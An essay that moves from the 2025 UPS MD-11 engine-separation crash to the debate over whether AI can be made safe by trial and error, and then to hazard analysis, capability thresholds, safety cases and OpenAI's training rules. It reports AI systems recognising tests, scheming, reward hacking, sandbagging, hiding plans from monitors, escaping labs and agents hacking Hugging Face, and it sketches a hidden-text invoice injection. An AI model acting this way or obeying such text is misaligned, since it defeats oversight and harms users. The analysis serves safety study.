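On 4 November 2025 the left engine of a UPS cargo aircraft, a McDonnell Douglas MD-11, broke away from the wing during takeoff from Louisville, Kentucky. The crash killed the three pilots and 12 people on the ground, one of whom died weeks later.

Investigators traced the separation to a bearing in the mount that attached the engine's support to the wing. Two metal lugs held the bearing, which had a ring called a race around it. Both the lugs and the race had fractured. AVweb's *NTSB Issues Update on UPS MD-11 Investigation* reports that fatigue, the slow growth of cracks under repeated loads, accounted for about 75 per cent of the fracture in the race.

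In February 2011 Boeing, which had taken over McDonnell Douglas, told operators that the part had failed four times on three aircraft, according to Bloomberg Government's *Boeing 2011 Warning May Offer Clues Into 2025 UPS Jet Crash* (2026). But its letter said that such a failure "would not result in a safety of flight condition", according to the NTSB's summary quoted by FlightGlobal. Jeff Guzzetti, a former crash investigator, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that this surprised him, because a 1980 McDonnell Douglas bulletin had classified failures of the bearing race as a safety of flight condition.

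The classification mattered because airlines use it to decide how urgently to inspect or replace a part. David Springer, a UPS engineering director, testified that the company relied on the manufacturer for data and for a judgement of whether the problem was critical to safety. Aviation Week reports that UPS reviewed the issue in 2008 and 2011 and reached the same conclusion both times. The NTSB has since found ten more cases of these bearings failing in service.

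A cracked race may look harmless if the lugs around it stay intact. Springer said that the broken races were damaging the lugs and that this damage led to the accident. Boeing's 2011 letter did not mention damage to the lugs. An engineer carrying out a failure mode and effects analysis would have needed to trace the effects of a cracked race from the bearing to the lugs and then to the engine to see that such a small part could bring down the aircraft.

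## Can powerful AI be made safe by trial and error? The argument from 2002 to 2026

People can learn from an accident only if somebody survives it, and *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) considered disasters that would leave nobody able to learn. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, defined an *existential risk* as one that could wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He observed that people had learned by trial and error to handle dangers such as car crashes, epidemics and the explosion at Chernobyl, and that humanity as a whole carried on after each disaster. Humanity could not carry on that way after an existential catastrophe, so he called a reactive approach unworkable and argued that people would have to foresee new threats and pay to prevent them.

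Bostrom counted the first atomic bomb test as the first existential risk people created, even though it could not have ignited the atmosphere, because people have to make decisions based on what they know at the time. His list of future risks included a badly programmed superintelligence. If someone asked it to solve a mathematical problem, it might turn all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

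Two remarks in the same paper complicate his conclusion. He kept a category for dangers that nobody had yet imagined, which foresight can do little about. He also noted that small meteor impacts help people estimate the risk from a large one, so people can sometimes learn about a final catastrophe from milder events. Much of the later dispute about AI is over whether developers can learn about dangerous systems from present ones in the same way.

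### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the argument its best-known form for AI in 2022. He was writing about *alignment*, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. He argued that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system that could kill everyone if its goals were wrong. He accepted that they could learn plenty from weaker systems first. He also thought people would eventually solve the problem if they had a century and unlimited retries.

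Retries help even people who learn nothing from failure. Suppose that a method of alignment has a 70 per cent chance of working each time someone tries it. With three independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.3³ = 97.3 per cent

With a single attempt it stays at 70 per cent. Engineers normally do even better on later attempts, because they learn from each failure what to change.

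Yudkowsky's argument rests on three premises:

1. The first dangerous system will differ from the systems that developers have tested, because greater ability gives it options that weaker systems never had.
2. It may behave differently during tests. A system that understands its situation could act as its developers wish until they can no longer stop it.
3. Its failure would be irreversible.

An AI system has to be fairly capable before it can deliberately deceive its developers. He also argued that if deception is a typical alignment problem in how much capability it requires, about half of the others will first appear later, when a system may already be able to hide them.

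Yudkowsky did not expect developers to manage this. In an April 2022 post, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, he wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment "or even try very hard", as Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

### How testing and fixing can fail

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that if ordinary trial and error works for AI, humanity will probably survive, because companies will fix visible faults anyway. He therefore wants safety researchers to concentrate on cases where trial and error doesn't work. The two familiar cases are a sudden jump in ability and deliberate deception, but he thinks simpler failures are at least as likely.

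One problem is that people reward the appearance of success. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop their programs from reporting errors, and customers have as much trouble as before. He sees the same flaw in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people rate an AI system's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more common. In one experiment, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the viewer, so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball.

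People can also fail to ask the right question. Wentworth imagines asking an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for his garage. The generator works, he publishes the plans, and someone later discovers that it is easy to turn into a bomb. No test of the generator as a power source would have revealed this. His historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but poisoned people slowly. A test would have had to run for decades on a large scale to show the harm.

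A commenter on the essay objected that Wentworth treats testing and fixing as either working or failing. The commenter argued that it could work to varying degrees, and that humanity would survive if it worked well enough. RLHF would then be useful if it fixed more faults than it hid. Wentworth replied that companies will use RLHF whether or not safety researchers work on it, and that he thinks the chance of trial and error failing for advanced AI is close to 100 per cent.

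His examples do not support that much confidence. They show that people can overlook a fault for a long time, as also happened with arsenic in orchard soils, but governments did eventually take lead out of petrol. His conclusion follows only if the hidden fault is also one that people cannot survive or reverse.

### Space probes, reactors and superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, brought the argument to a wider public in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They define superintelligence as AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task, and argue that if anyone builds it with anything like present methods, it will kill everyone. In his review of the book, Adler divides the case into three claims: the system will have goals its developers did not intend, it will pursue those goals better without people in the way, and it will be able to remove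 them.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, illustrates the first claim with an example from the book. Evolution favoured people who liked nourishing food, but nobody could have predicted from this that their descendants would prefer fat and sugar frozen, as ice cream. Similarly, developers know how they train a model but cannot tell exactly what goals the training will produce.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can test their ideas while an AI is too weak to resist correction, but that those ideas must already work by the time it can kill everyone. They call this gap between "before and after" the central difficulty. They compare it to sending a probe to Mars, since engineers can only approximate Martian conditions on Earth, and to building nuclear reactors, but they think AI is harder than both. NASA can pay for another probe if one fails. Reactor physicists know the exact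 rate of neutron multiplication at which a reaction runs out of control, whereas nobody knows the corresponding threshold for AI.

Yudkowsky later returned to the theme in a post listed by Pulse Augur, a news aggregator. The post opens with Viking 1, which NASA landed on Mars in 1976. The lander worked for six years. Then controllers sent it new instructions for charging its batteries, which overwrote the data it used to aim its antenna, and they lost contact. They couldn't correct the mistake because it had cut their only link to the lander.

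Viking 1 also complicates the pessimists' argument. It was NASA's first attempt to land on Mars and it succeeded, so engineers can sometimes get a difficult thing right the first time. But those engineers had a well-tested theory of how spacecraft move, and Yudkowsky and Soares deny that AI developers have anything comparable.

If developers could detect a misaligned system early and switch it off, they would get a second attempt. Adler replies that the detector and the switch would then have to work the first time, though he is torn about this because extra protection should help somewhat. A detector may be easier to build than an aligned superintelligence, just as a smoke alarm is simpler than a fireproof house. The detector's value depends on whether the AI can recognise and defeat it.

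The third claim divides people who otherwise agree. Adler reports that the journalist Timothy B. Lee fully expects an AI system to someday copy itself out of a laboratory, spread across the internet and do significant damage. But Lee doubts that such a system could cause human extinction, partly because he doubts that intelligence alone gives so much power. If he is right, the escape would be a terrible accident that people could learn from.

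### What developers can learn from weaker systems

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF while at OpenAI, accepts much of this in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly taking control from humanity, and that developers must succeed on the critical try. But he thinks they can learn something about alignment from earlier experiments and failures, and says that Yudkowsky often blurs the claim that they can't with the claim that they must succeed on the critical try. Yudkowsky grants that weaker systems provide information, so the two disagree about how much of it will still apply to stronger ones.

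Christiano expects a good deal to carry over from weaker AIs to stronger ones because he expects intelligence to increase gradually. Developers can keep training and correcting a system as it improves, so no method has to keep working through one drastic change. Training also rewards systems for doing impressive things, so it would tend to select against an AI that hid its full abilities. People should therefore see AIs with slightly lesser abilities before anyone has one that could overpower humanity with exotic technology. Those earlier AIs could also speed up alignment research.

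He also answers the argument that deception will hide later problems. Researchers can study deception in weaker systems. If they fail to solve it, the problems it hides make no difference, because deception alone is fatal. If they solve it, they can see the other problems and work on them. The hidden problems therefore do not lower the overall chance of success, provided that researchers can tell whether they have really solved deception.

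Christiano is less hopeful about institutions. People usually settle technical disputes by seeing which approach fails, but companies can probably sell valuable AI products without solving alignment. Satisfied customers will not force developers to solve it before the danger is great. He also writes that no current alignment plan has a particularly high chance of working without a lot of revision.

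*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* considers a narrower hope, that developers could start with a somewhat powerful AI that accepts correction in familiar situations and carefully work towards one that accepts correction in all situations. Its author still thinks trying to build a superintelligence this way would be reckless and probably fail.

### OpenAI's case for learning by release

OpenAI turned a similar expectation of gradual progress into a policy called *iterative deployment*. The company releases increasingly capable models and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an early statement of the policy, said that a gradual transition would give people and governments time to adapt while the stakes were relatively low. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people at all kinds of mental work.

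In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had once expected AGI to arrive suddenly, in which case developers could only have practised for that moment. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, people learn how to make the next system safe by using the current one, so releasing models helps safety.

OpenAI qualified this heavily. It wrote that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It promised to act before risks fully developed and to study dangerous behaviour in secure settings. If a model's risks became unacceptable, OpenAI might release it only to trusted users, or withhold the model and release tools it had made. The policy therefore includes many proactive safety measures, but OpenAI's developers would need to recognise in advance which models needed them.

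OpenAI had cited GPT-2, a language model it held back in 2019, as an example of the caution that followed from expecting a sudden AGI breakthrough. Miles Brundage, who once led OpenAI's policy research, objected that the company had released GPT-2 in stages, which was already iterative deployment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. His larger worry, Fortune (2025) reports, was that OpenAI's new statement subtly favoured releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

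MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, which gives one author's view, argues that gradual progress is not necessarily safe. Forecasters call progress continuous when it follows the past trend, but that trend can be very fast and can lead to disaster. OpenAI itself expected the change from today's world to the world after AGI to be greater than the change since the 1500s, and to start within a few years.

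The article also objects to OpenAI's hope that more capable AI will help to align superintelligence. That work requires a very capable AI, and nobody knows whether AI will become capable enough to do it before becoming capable enough to cause a catastrophe, or how far apart those two levels are. OpenAI acknowledged that its approach was unproven. It later called the risks of superintelligent systems potentially catastrophic in *AI progress and recommendations*, and said that research might show whether the whole field should slow down.

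### The case for resilience

Other writers oppose heavy precaution because they doubt that anyone can choose the right precautions in advance. AEI's *Searching for (AI) Safety* (2024), a post from an American think tank, applies Wildavsky's ideas to a California AI safety bill that the governor had vetoed. It criticises the bill for assuming that a government committee could pick the right safety measures. The post argues that people have to search for safety and can find it only by developing AI further. It also repeats Wildavsky's claim that a system stays adaptable only if its parts face risks, and concludes that freely available AI models are essential to safety.

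Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* likewise inspired *Permissionless Innovation*, a book by the American policy analyst Adam Thierer, who has extended Wildavsky's framework to AI. He stresses that restrictions on new technology also preserve old dangers. For example, if AI could find a better treatment for sepsis and a rule delayed that treatment, some patients would die who could have been saved.

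Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, defended resilience in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, because organisations change slowly, and they think this will leave time to adapt. They would rather strengthen potential targets of AI-assisted attacks, such as insecure software, than restrict access to powerful models. Restrictions could leave everyone dependent on a few companies and their safeguards.

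Some critics of the first-critical-try argument reply that nobody will give an AI great power until it has proved reliable in less important work, where a system that badly misread its instructions would fail. Sensible employers treat new staff this way, but an AI system may take access that nobody has given it. In July 2026, for example, AI agents running on OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Earlier trials are also poor evidence about a system that behaves well only until it has power.

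Resilience works best when damage stays small or builds slowly enough for people to respond. Freely available AI models make responding harder because anyone can keep a copy and modify it, so developers cannot recall a model that researchers later find to be dangerous. Publicly releasing such a model is a large trial that nobody can stop, unlike the many small trials Wildavsky recommended.

Jason Crawford, who founded The Roots of Progress, largely agrees with Wildavsky, but makes an exception for existential catastrophes and wants more analysis and planning as the possible harm grows. In his plea for solutionism, he treats safety as part of technological progress and welcomes the testing that now precedes new medicines and buildings. He also thinks excessive caution has stunted nuclear power and delayed life-saving treatments. He hopes AI regulation will be more like the American approach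 to self-driving cars, which companies have introduced in small steps, than the approval process for nuclear reactors.

### Altman and Amodei in September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to slow down. The news agency ANI reports that he proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Financial Express reports that he said this could be done without giving up commercial advantage or America's lead in AI. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, was among the executives who quickly supported him.

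Three days later Altman told a conference in San Francisco that "some degree of accidents are unavoidable with new technology". According to The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026), he named the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Transportation Safety Board as models, and said the industry would learn as much as it could from each accident. He also wanted AI companies to report their accidents openly. He accepted that the public was right to fear losing control of AI, and said that work on alignment, safety and monitoring had to stay ahead of the models' capabilities. If companies could not keep it ahead, he said, they should be willing to slow down.

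Altman later clarified that he did not mean to equate the attack on Hugging Face, which he had mentioned, with a plane crash, which he called "a much worse thing". Financial Express quotes him as saying that learning quickly from even small accidents might let the industry avoid ever facing stakes that high.

The clarification makes his position stronger, because it means learning from small failures before a large one happens. Aviation does this with near misses, although the collision over the Potomac showed that an agency can have warnings and still not act on them in time. Besides investigations, aviation safety relies on the FAA approving each new type of airliner before it carries passengers. American regulators had no comparable approval process for AI models when Altman spoke.

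Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the same conference that companies could have both speed and safety. He advised them to run as fast as they could, and to pause if a company seemed out of control or a product was not going to be safe. David Sacks, a presidential adviser, said developers who wanted to slow down should do so without pretending they needed anyone's permission.

Altman, Amodei and Huang all accept that a company should sometimes slow down, but they differ over what should prompt it to. Huang's rule, and to some extent Altman's, depends on a company noticing that it is losing control while it can still act. If a model can hide its faults from its developers, they may not notice in time.

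### Testing the conditions for learning

Whether trial and error can work for AI depends on the same five conditions that shaped how people learned about pesticides, cars and aircraft. There is now some evidence from AI on each.

**Noticing the failure.** People noticed the attack on Hugging Face, so AI systems do sometimes give visible warnings. But they may give fewer as they learn to recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed AI models records of tests and of real use, and asked which were which. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and about 92 per cent for people.

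Another 2025 experiment suggests that recognising a test changes how a model behaves. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI systems, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by withholding information. Across their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the model also mentioned more often in its written reasoning that it might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

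A simple calculation shows how much this weakens a clean test record. After 1,000 tests without misconduct, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate of misconduct at 0.3 per cent. Now suppose that the model recognises 80 per cent of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 200 tests provide any evidence, and the limit becomes

3 / 200 = 1.5 per cent

If the model recognises every test, its test results are no evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. The developer usually does not know what share of the tests the model recognises, and cannot safely rely on the model to report it.

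Humanity has survived every AI accident so far, and by Altman's account even the attack on Hugging Face was far less serious than a plane crash. Supporters of gradual learning expect dangerous behaviour to grow in steps that people can survive. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that AI might do nothing unmistakably alarming while it is still too weak to be dangerous. They also expect people to have grown used to small escape attempts by the time one succeeds, as NASA's managers grew used to damaged O-rings. The accidents so far don't show who is right, because nobody has yet run a system of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

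**Finding the cause.** Crash investigators can examine a broken part under a microscope. An AI model consists of an enormous number of numerical values adjusted during training, and researchers can only partly explain how these produce a particular action. Unlike crash investigators, they can repeat an experiment thousands of times, changing one detail at a time. But a developer who trains away the visible behaviour without understanding its cause may do what Wentworth's software developers did with their error messages.

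In "Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?", *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that warnings are useless to people who do not know what to do about them. Its example is the *Titan*, a submersible that carried paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*. In 2022, sensors recorded a loud bang and changes in the hull. The company kept diving, and the hull collapsed the next year, killing five people. However, the company could have stopped diving without understanding what was wrong with the hull. AI developers can likewise pause without knowing the cause of a fault, although a developer that pauses loses ground to its competitors.

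**Correcting it in time.** Software has an advantage over cars here. A company that runs a model on its own computers can change it for every user at once, while a carmaker has to persuade owners to bring their cars in. The difficulty is the speed of development. Suppose that a company introduces a more capable model every four months and needs a year to notice a fault, explain it and test a correction. By then it will have introduced

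12 / 4 = 3 further models

and the correction may not suit them. Altman told the conference that he did not think people had expected models to come so far so fast, so even those who build them may misjudge how long they have.

Lessons from earlier AI models help only if they still apply to later ones. Some do. Developers have used RLHF on several generations of models, and the outputs of each have shown them what to adjust in the next. But a method that has worked can stop working, as DDT did for Swedish farmers when the flies became resistant. A safety method that relies on people checking an AI system's answers could fail when they no longer understand the answers. OpenAI said in 2023 that its methods at the time would not carry over to superintelligence for this reason.

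The evidence supports trial and error for failures that people can see, contain and reverse, as they can with most failures of present AI systems. The evidence is much weaker for a system that could hide its goals and prevent anyone from correcting it. Developers of such a system would have to rely on what they learned beforehand, and they cannot fully check how much of it still applies.

### Facts, and how much risk to accept

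Much of the dispute is about facts:

| | Will dangerous AI differ sharply from tested AI? | Could tests miss its faults? | Could one failure be permanent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Christiano | Probably not, if training is continuous | Yes, but researchers can study deception first | Yes |
| OpenAI in 2025 | Not suddenly, though old lessons may fail | Yes, so it also monitors models in use | Yes |
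| Narayanan and Kapoor | No, because AI will spread slowly | Yes, but it is an engineering problem | Unlikely, because AI will not get that much power |

Experiments could narrow some of these disagreements, although researchers cannot safely test whether a superintelligence would kill everyone. They could measure how often a safety method that works on one generation of models fails on the next, or train a model to hide a fault and see whether a separate team can find it.

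Even people who agreed on all these facts could disagree about how much risk to accept and who bears the burden of proof. Adler thinks that even a 1 or 2 per cent chance of human extinction is outlandish if anyone can do something about it. Altman told *Fortune* that he had no idea how anyone could arrive at a figure such as 10 per cent, but that companies must not run risks of that size. The MIRI article calls for developers to show that superintelligence will not kill everyone before they build it, while Wildavsky rejected any rule that demands a guarantee of safety before a trial.

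The value that people place on future generations matters too. In his 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom took 10¹⁶, or ten thousand trillion, as a cautious estimate of how many people could live on Earth in future. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save, on average,

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 100 million lives

Someone who counts future people this way will accept almost any delay that makes extinction less likely. Many others give far less weight to lives that may never begin, so the harm caused by delay matters more to them.

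Suppose that 10 million people would die during a five-year delay whom AI-assisted medicine could have saved, and that the delay would cut the chance of extinction from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, the lower risk would save an average of 80 million lives, eight times the number of deaths from the delay. If the delay cut the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, it would save an average of 8 million lives, which is fewer than the 10 million deaths it would cause.

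## Hazard analysis and safety cases for AI, 2020 to 2026

AI researchers began borrowing failure analysis from older industries several years before the incidents of 2026. In 2020 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues proposed a procedure for auditing AI systems before release, which included failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues asked 30 people who worked on machine learning in industry about FMEA and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from Nancy Leveson's school of safety engineering. Rismani's team concluded in 2023 that both methods could add structure to inconsistent risk reviews but would be hard to adopt in such a fast-moving industry.

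Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that all the leading AI developers had published safety frameworks, but that none of the frameworks described a systematic way to look for hazards. They mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which borrowed from aviation and nuclear power, urged developers to do most of this work before the final training run. A developer that finds a serious problem later may have to repeat months of expensive training.

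### STPA on a decision to release a model

Analysts who use STPA look for ways that people or machines could lose control of a process, even if every part works. Suppose a company has built an AI assistant that reads invoices and pays them for small businesses. A committee at the company decides when to release the assistant and when to withdraw it. Criminals can add text to an invoice in a color too pale for a person to notice, telling the assistant to send the money to their account.

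The analysts first list unacceptable losses, such as customers losing money, and the hazards that could lead to them. The main hazard is an assistant that follows instructions from strangers. The analysts then turn this hazard into a system-wide rule that the assistant must pay only accounts the customer has approved.

They then draw the *control structure*, which records who gives instructions to whom and what information should come back:

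| Controller | Controls | Instructions | Feedback it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release committee | Engineers | Release or withdraw the assistant | Test results, reports of theft |
| Engineers | Assistant | Start, stop or change it | Records of its payments |
| Assistant | Customers' payments | Pay or hold an invoice | Confirmation from the bank |

The third step is to find *unsafe control actions*. For each instruction, the analysts ask whether harm could follow if the controller fails to give it, gives it in the wrong circumstances, gives it at the wrong time, or keeps it in force for the wrong length of time:

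| Instruction | Not given | Given wrongly | Wrong time | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Customers keep an older, less safe version | The assistant obeys hidden text | The committee approves before testers finish | Approval still stands after engineers give the assistant new powers |
| Withdraw | Thefts continue | Customers cannot pay their staff that day | The committee acts after two weeks of thefts | Engineers restore the assistant before they have fixed it |

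Finally, the analysts write *loss scenarios*, which explain how each unsafe action could happen. For example, the committee might approve a dangerous assistant because it correctly paid all 3,000 invoices in a test that used invoices from the company's own suppliers. By the rule of three, the assistant probably makes mistakes on fewer than 1 in 1,000 honest invoices. But none of the test invoices were forged, so the committee still doesn't know how the assistant handles forged ones.

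Withdrawal could come late because only the committee, which meets every two weeks, can order it. If criminals rob 40 customers a day, they could rob 560 between meetings. An engineer on duty who could stop payments within an hour would reduce that to about two customers.

The committee might also never hear about the thefts. Customers call the support desk, where managers judge staff by how quickly they finish each call, and the staff record the missing money as a billing question. The committee's weekly report counts only the hours when the assistant was offline, and there were none, so the committee sees no reason to call an emergency meeting.

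An FMEA of the assistant would trace what would happen if the software, the computers or the link to the bank broke. A thorough analyst might include obeying hidden text as a failure mode. The slow committee and the misfiled complaints would probably not appear, because neither is a broken part. The testers ran every planned test, the support staff met their targets, and the committee met on schedule.

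STPA also has limitations. If the analysts leave the support desk off their diagram, they will not notice that its reports reach no one. The method gives no probabilities, and it largely treats the AI model as a black box whose behaviour other parts of the system must constrain.

Mylius concludes that STPA can reveal causes that unstructured discussion may miss, and suggests using it to check the coverage of developers' existing tests and emergency plans. He also cites a pilot study at Google. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in an online service, and Google judged that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The result is encouraging, but Google was trying to keep a service running, and it made its judgement with hindsight. Nobody yet knows what share of an AI system's hazards an STPA team would find.

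### Putting numbers on AI risk

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates the likelihoods that STPA leaves out. In 2025 Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues adapted it for AI. Assessors using their method start from a model's abilities, trace the paths by which each could harm society, and place each path in a band of likelihood and severity. They also record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate so that others can challenge them.

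A simple model of criminal misuse shows how such an estimate works. Suppose that 200 groups want to attack power grids, that 10 per cent of them get past an AI model's refusals, and that 5 per cent of those succeed when they would otherwise have failed. The model then causes an average of

200 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 1 extra attack a year

If each of the three numbers could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, the answer could be anywhere from one attack in 27 years to 27 attacks a year.

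The 1975 reactor study could use failure rates for pumps and valves from coal and oil power stations. Analysts assessing AI have no similar records, so they rely heavily on expert opinion and test scores. Criminal misuse is also harder to predict than equipment failure, because criminals change their methods when a safeguard stops them.

Such a model can still help a developer choose between remedies. If better refusals let through only 1 per cent of the groups, there would be a tenth as many extra attacks, whatever the other two numbers are. Developers have mostly avoided estimating total risk and have instead promised to act when an AI model reaches a certain level of ability.

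### Capability thresholds

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer has promised to add safeguards or stop. A company might decide not to release a model that can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus unless experts have tried and failed to defeat its safeguards. This is proactive because a test result triggers the safeguards before anyone has made the virus. American regulators took a similar approach to recombinant DNA research in the 1970s.

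In 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described the idea as setting risk thresholds in advance, committing to specific measures at each, and being ready to pause if those measures were not in place. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared the early policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards fell short.

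OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for models that could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the High level could make existing routes to such harm much more dangerous, and OpenAI will not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model at the Critical level could create unprecedented routes to such harm, so OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

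Unlike the rules for airliners, the framework sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice. A board committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) found similar gaps in the first version of Anthropic's policy, which gave no rigorous justification for its numerical thresholds and left its higher safety levels open-ended. She pointed out that several models working together might cause a catastrophe that none could cause alone, and that a model might contribute to one indirectly. She also asked who would be accountable if a developer wrongly classed a dangerous model as safe.

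A model can score below a threshold by chance even when its real ability is above it. Suppose the threshold is 50 out of 100 test tasks, and the model solves 55 per cent of such tasks on average. It will score below 50 about 13 per cent of the time. Testers will underestimate the model more often if they give it too little time or poor tools, and a model that recognises the test might deliberately do badly.

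In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) defends these early policies despite their vagueness. He thinks rigorous risk management for AI could easily take decades to develop. He would rather have companies try rough commitments and revise them as they notice problems, much as they develop products. He suggests critics focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their rules and whether they resolve the questions they left open.

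Revising a safety policy can also weaken it. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on. The new version calls for a roadmap of safety work and a public risk report every three to six months. Senior executives, the board and an independent trust must also have a chance to block major advances. Mowshowitz still sees little in the policy that would bind the company, because Anthropic can change it at any time.

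### From thresholds to safety cases

When a model crosses a threshold, someone still has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. It proposed using safety cases, the structured arguments that Britain has required for offshore platforms since the Piper Alpha disaster.

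Joshua Clymer and colleagues set out the main kinds of argument in the same year. A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop the model if it tried, or that the model can be trusted not to try. The first argument is the easiest to test, but it is also the first to stop holding as models become more capable. Once a model can break into a power company's computers, its developer has to rely on the controls or on the model's good behaviour, and both are harder to prove.

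Specialists in older industries think AI researchers have borrowed only part of the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that engineers normally begin a safety case when they start designing a system and update it until they retire the system. Researchers on AI safety cases have mostly asked whether a finished model is safe to release. An airliner is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout its design, not merely because it passed its flight tests. By the same reasoning, the safety case for a model should cover earlier choices, such as whether to train it on material about biological weapons.

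Feakins and colleagues also criticise an AI safety case template that listed test results directly beneath the claim that a model posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument explaining why those results were enough. A regulator could agree with every result and still not know whether to accept the conclusion. They warn that safety cases written this way could become "paper safety", like the one for the Nimrod aircraft, which began from the assumption that the aircraft was safe.

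### OpenAI's rules for training

Both training and releasing a model can be dangerous. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts tasks and training makes its high-scoring behaviour more common. Many of the tasks involve running programs or using other tools, so a model can do harm outside the company before anyone decides to release it. OpenAI tightened its rules after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

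On 28 September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", but doubted that it could yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

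According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's technical guidelines call for staff and AI agents to check training tasks for flaws that would let a model score well by cheating. Automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, since the model might learn to write reasoning that scores well while hiding its plans. Developers should also strengthen the sandboxes that confine models, keep records that nobody can alter, and monitor agents as they work.

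Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI should decide whether a training run can go ahead. After the training team completes its documentation, another employee writes a dissent that looks for weaknesses and estimates the risk separately, and the team must respond. The documentation then goes to senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. A run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. OpenAI must also be ready to pause every affected run if someone discovers a flaw that undermines the safety case.

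These rules address some of the problems in the invoice example. The automatic pause does not have to wait for a committee, and the dissent resembles Leveson's proposal that analysts try to prove a system unsafe. But the dissenter and the leaders with vetoes all work for the company that wants the run to continue. Before *Challenger*'s last launch, engineers at its booster manufacturer also objected, and managers overruled them.

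OpenAI wants monitors that miss very few dangerous actions, but such monitors tend to raise more false alarms. Suppose agents complete a million tasks a day and do something dangerous in 100 of them. A monitor that catches 99 per cent of those cases but wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless tasks would produce about 99 real alerts and 1,000 false ones every day. Staff who find that ten out of eleven alerts are false may stop checking each one closely.

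In his newsletter thezvi, Mowshowitz wrote that full implementation would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of its current practice but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He wanted the board and technical staff to have vetoes too. He also wanted OpenAI to count any attempt by a model to do something forbidden as an incident, even if a safeguard stops it, which would treat blocked attempts as near misses.

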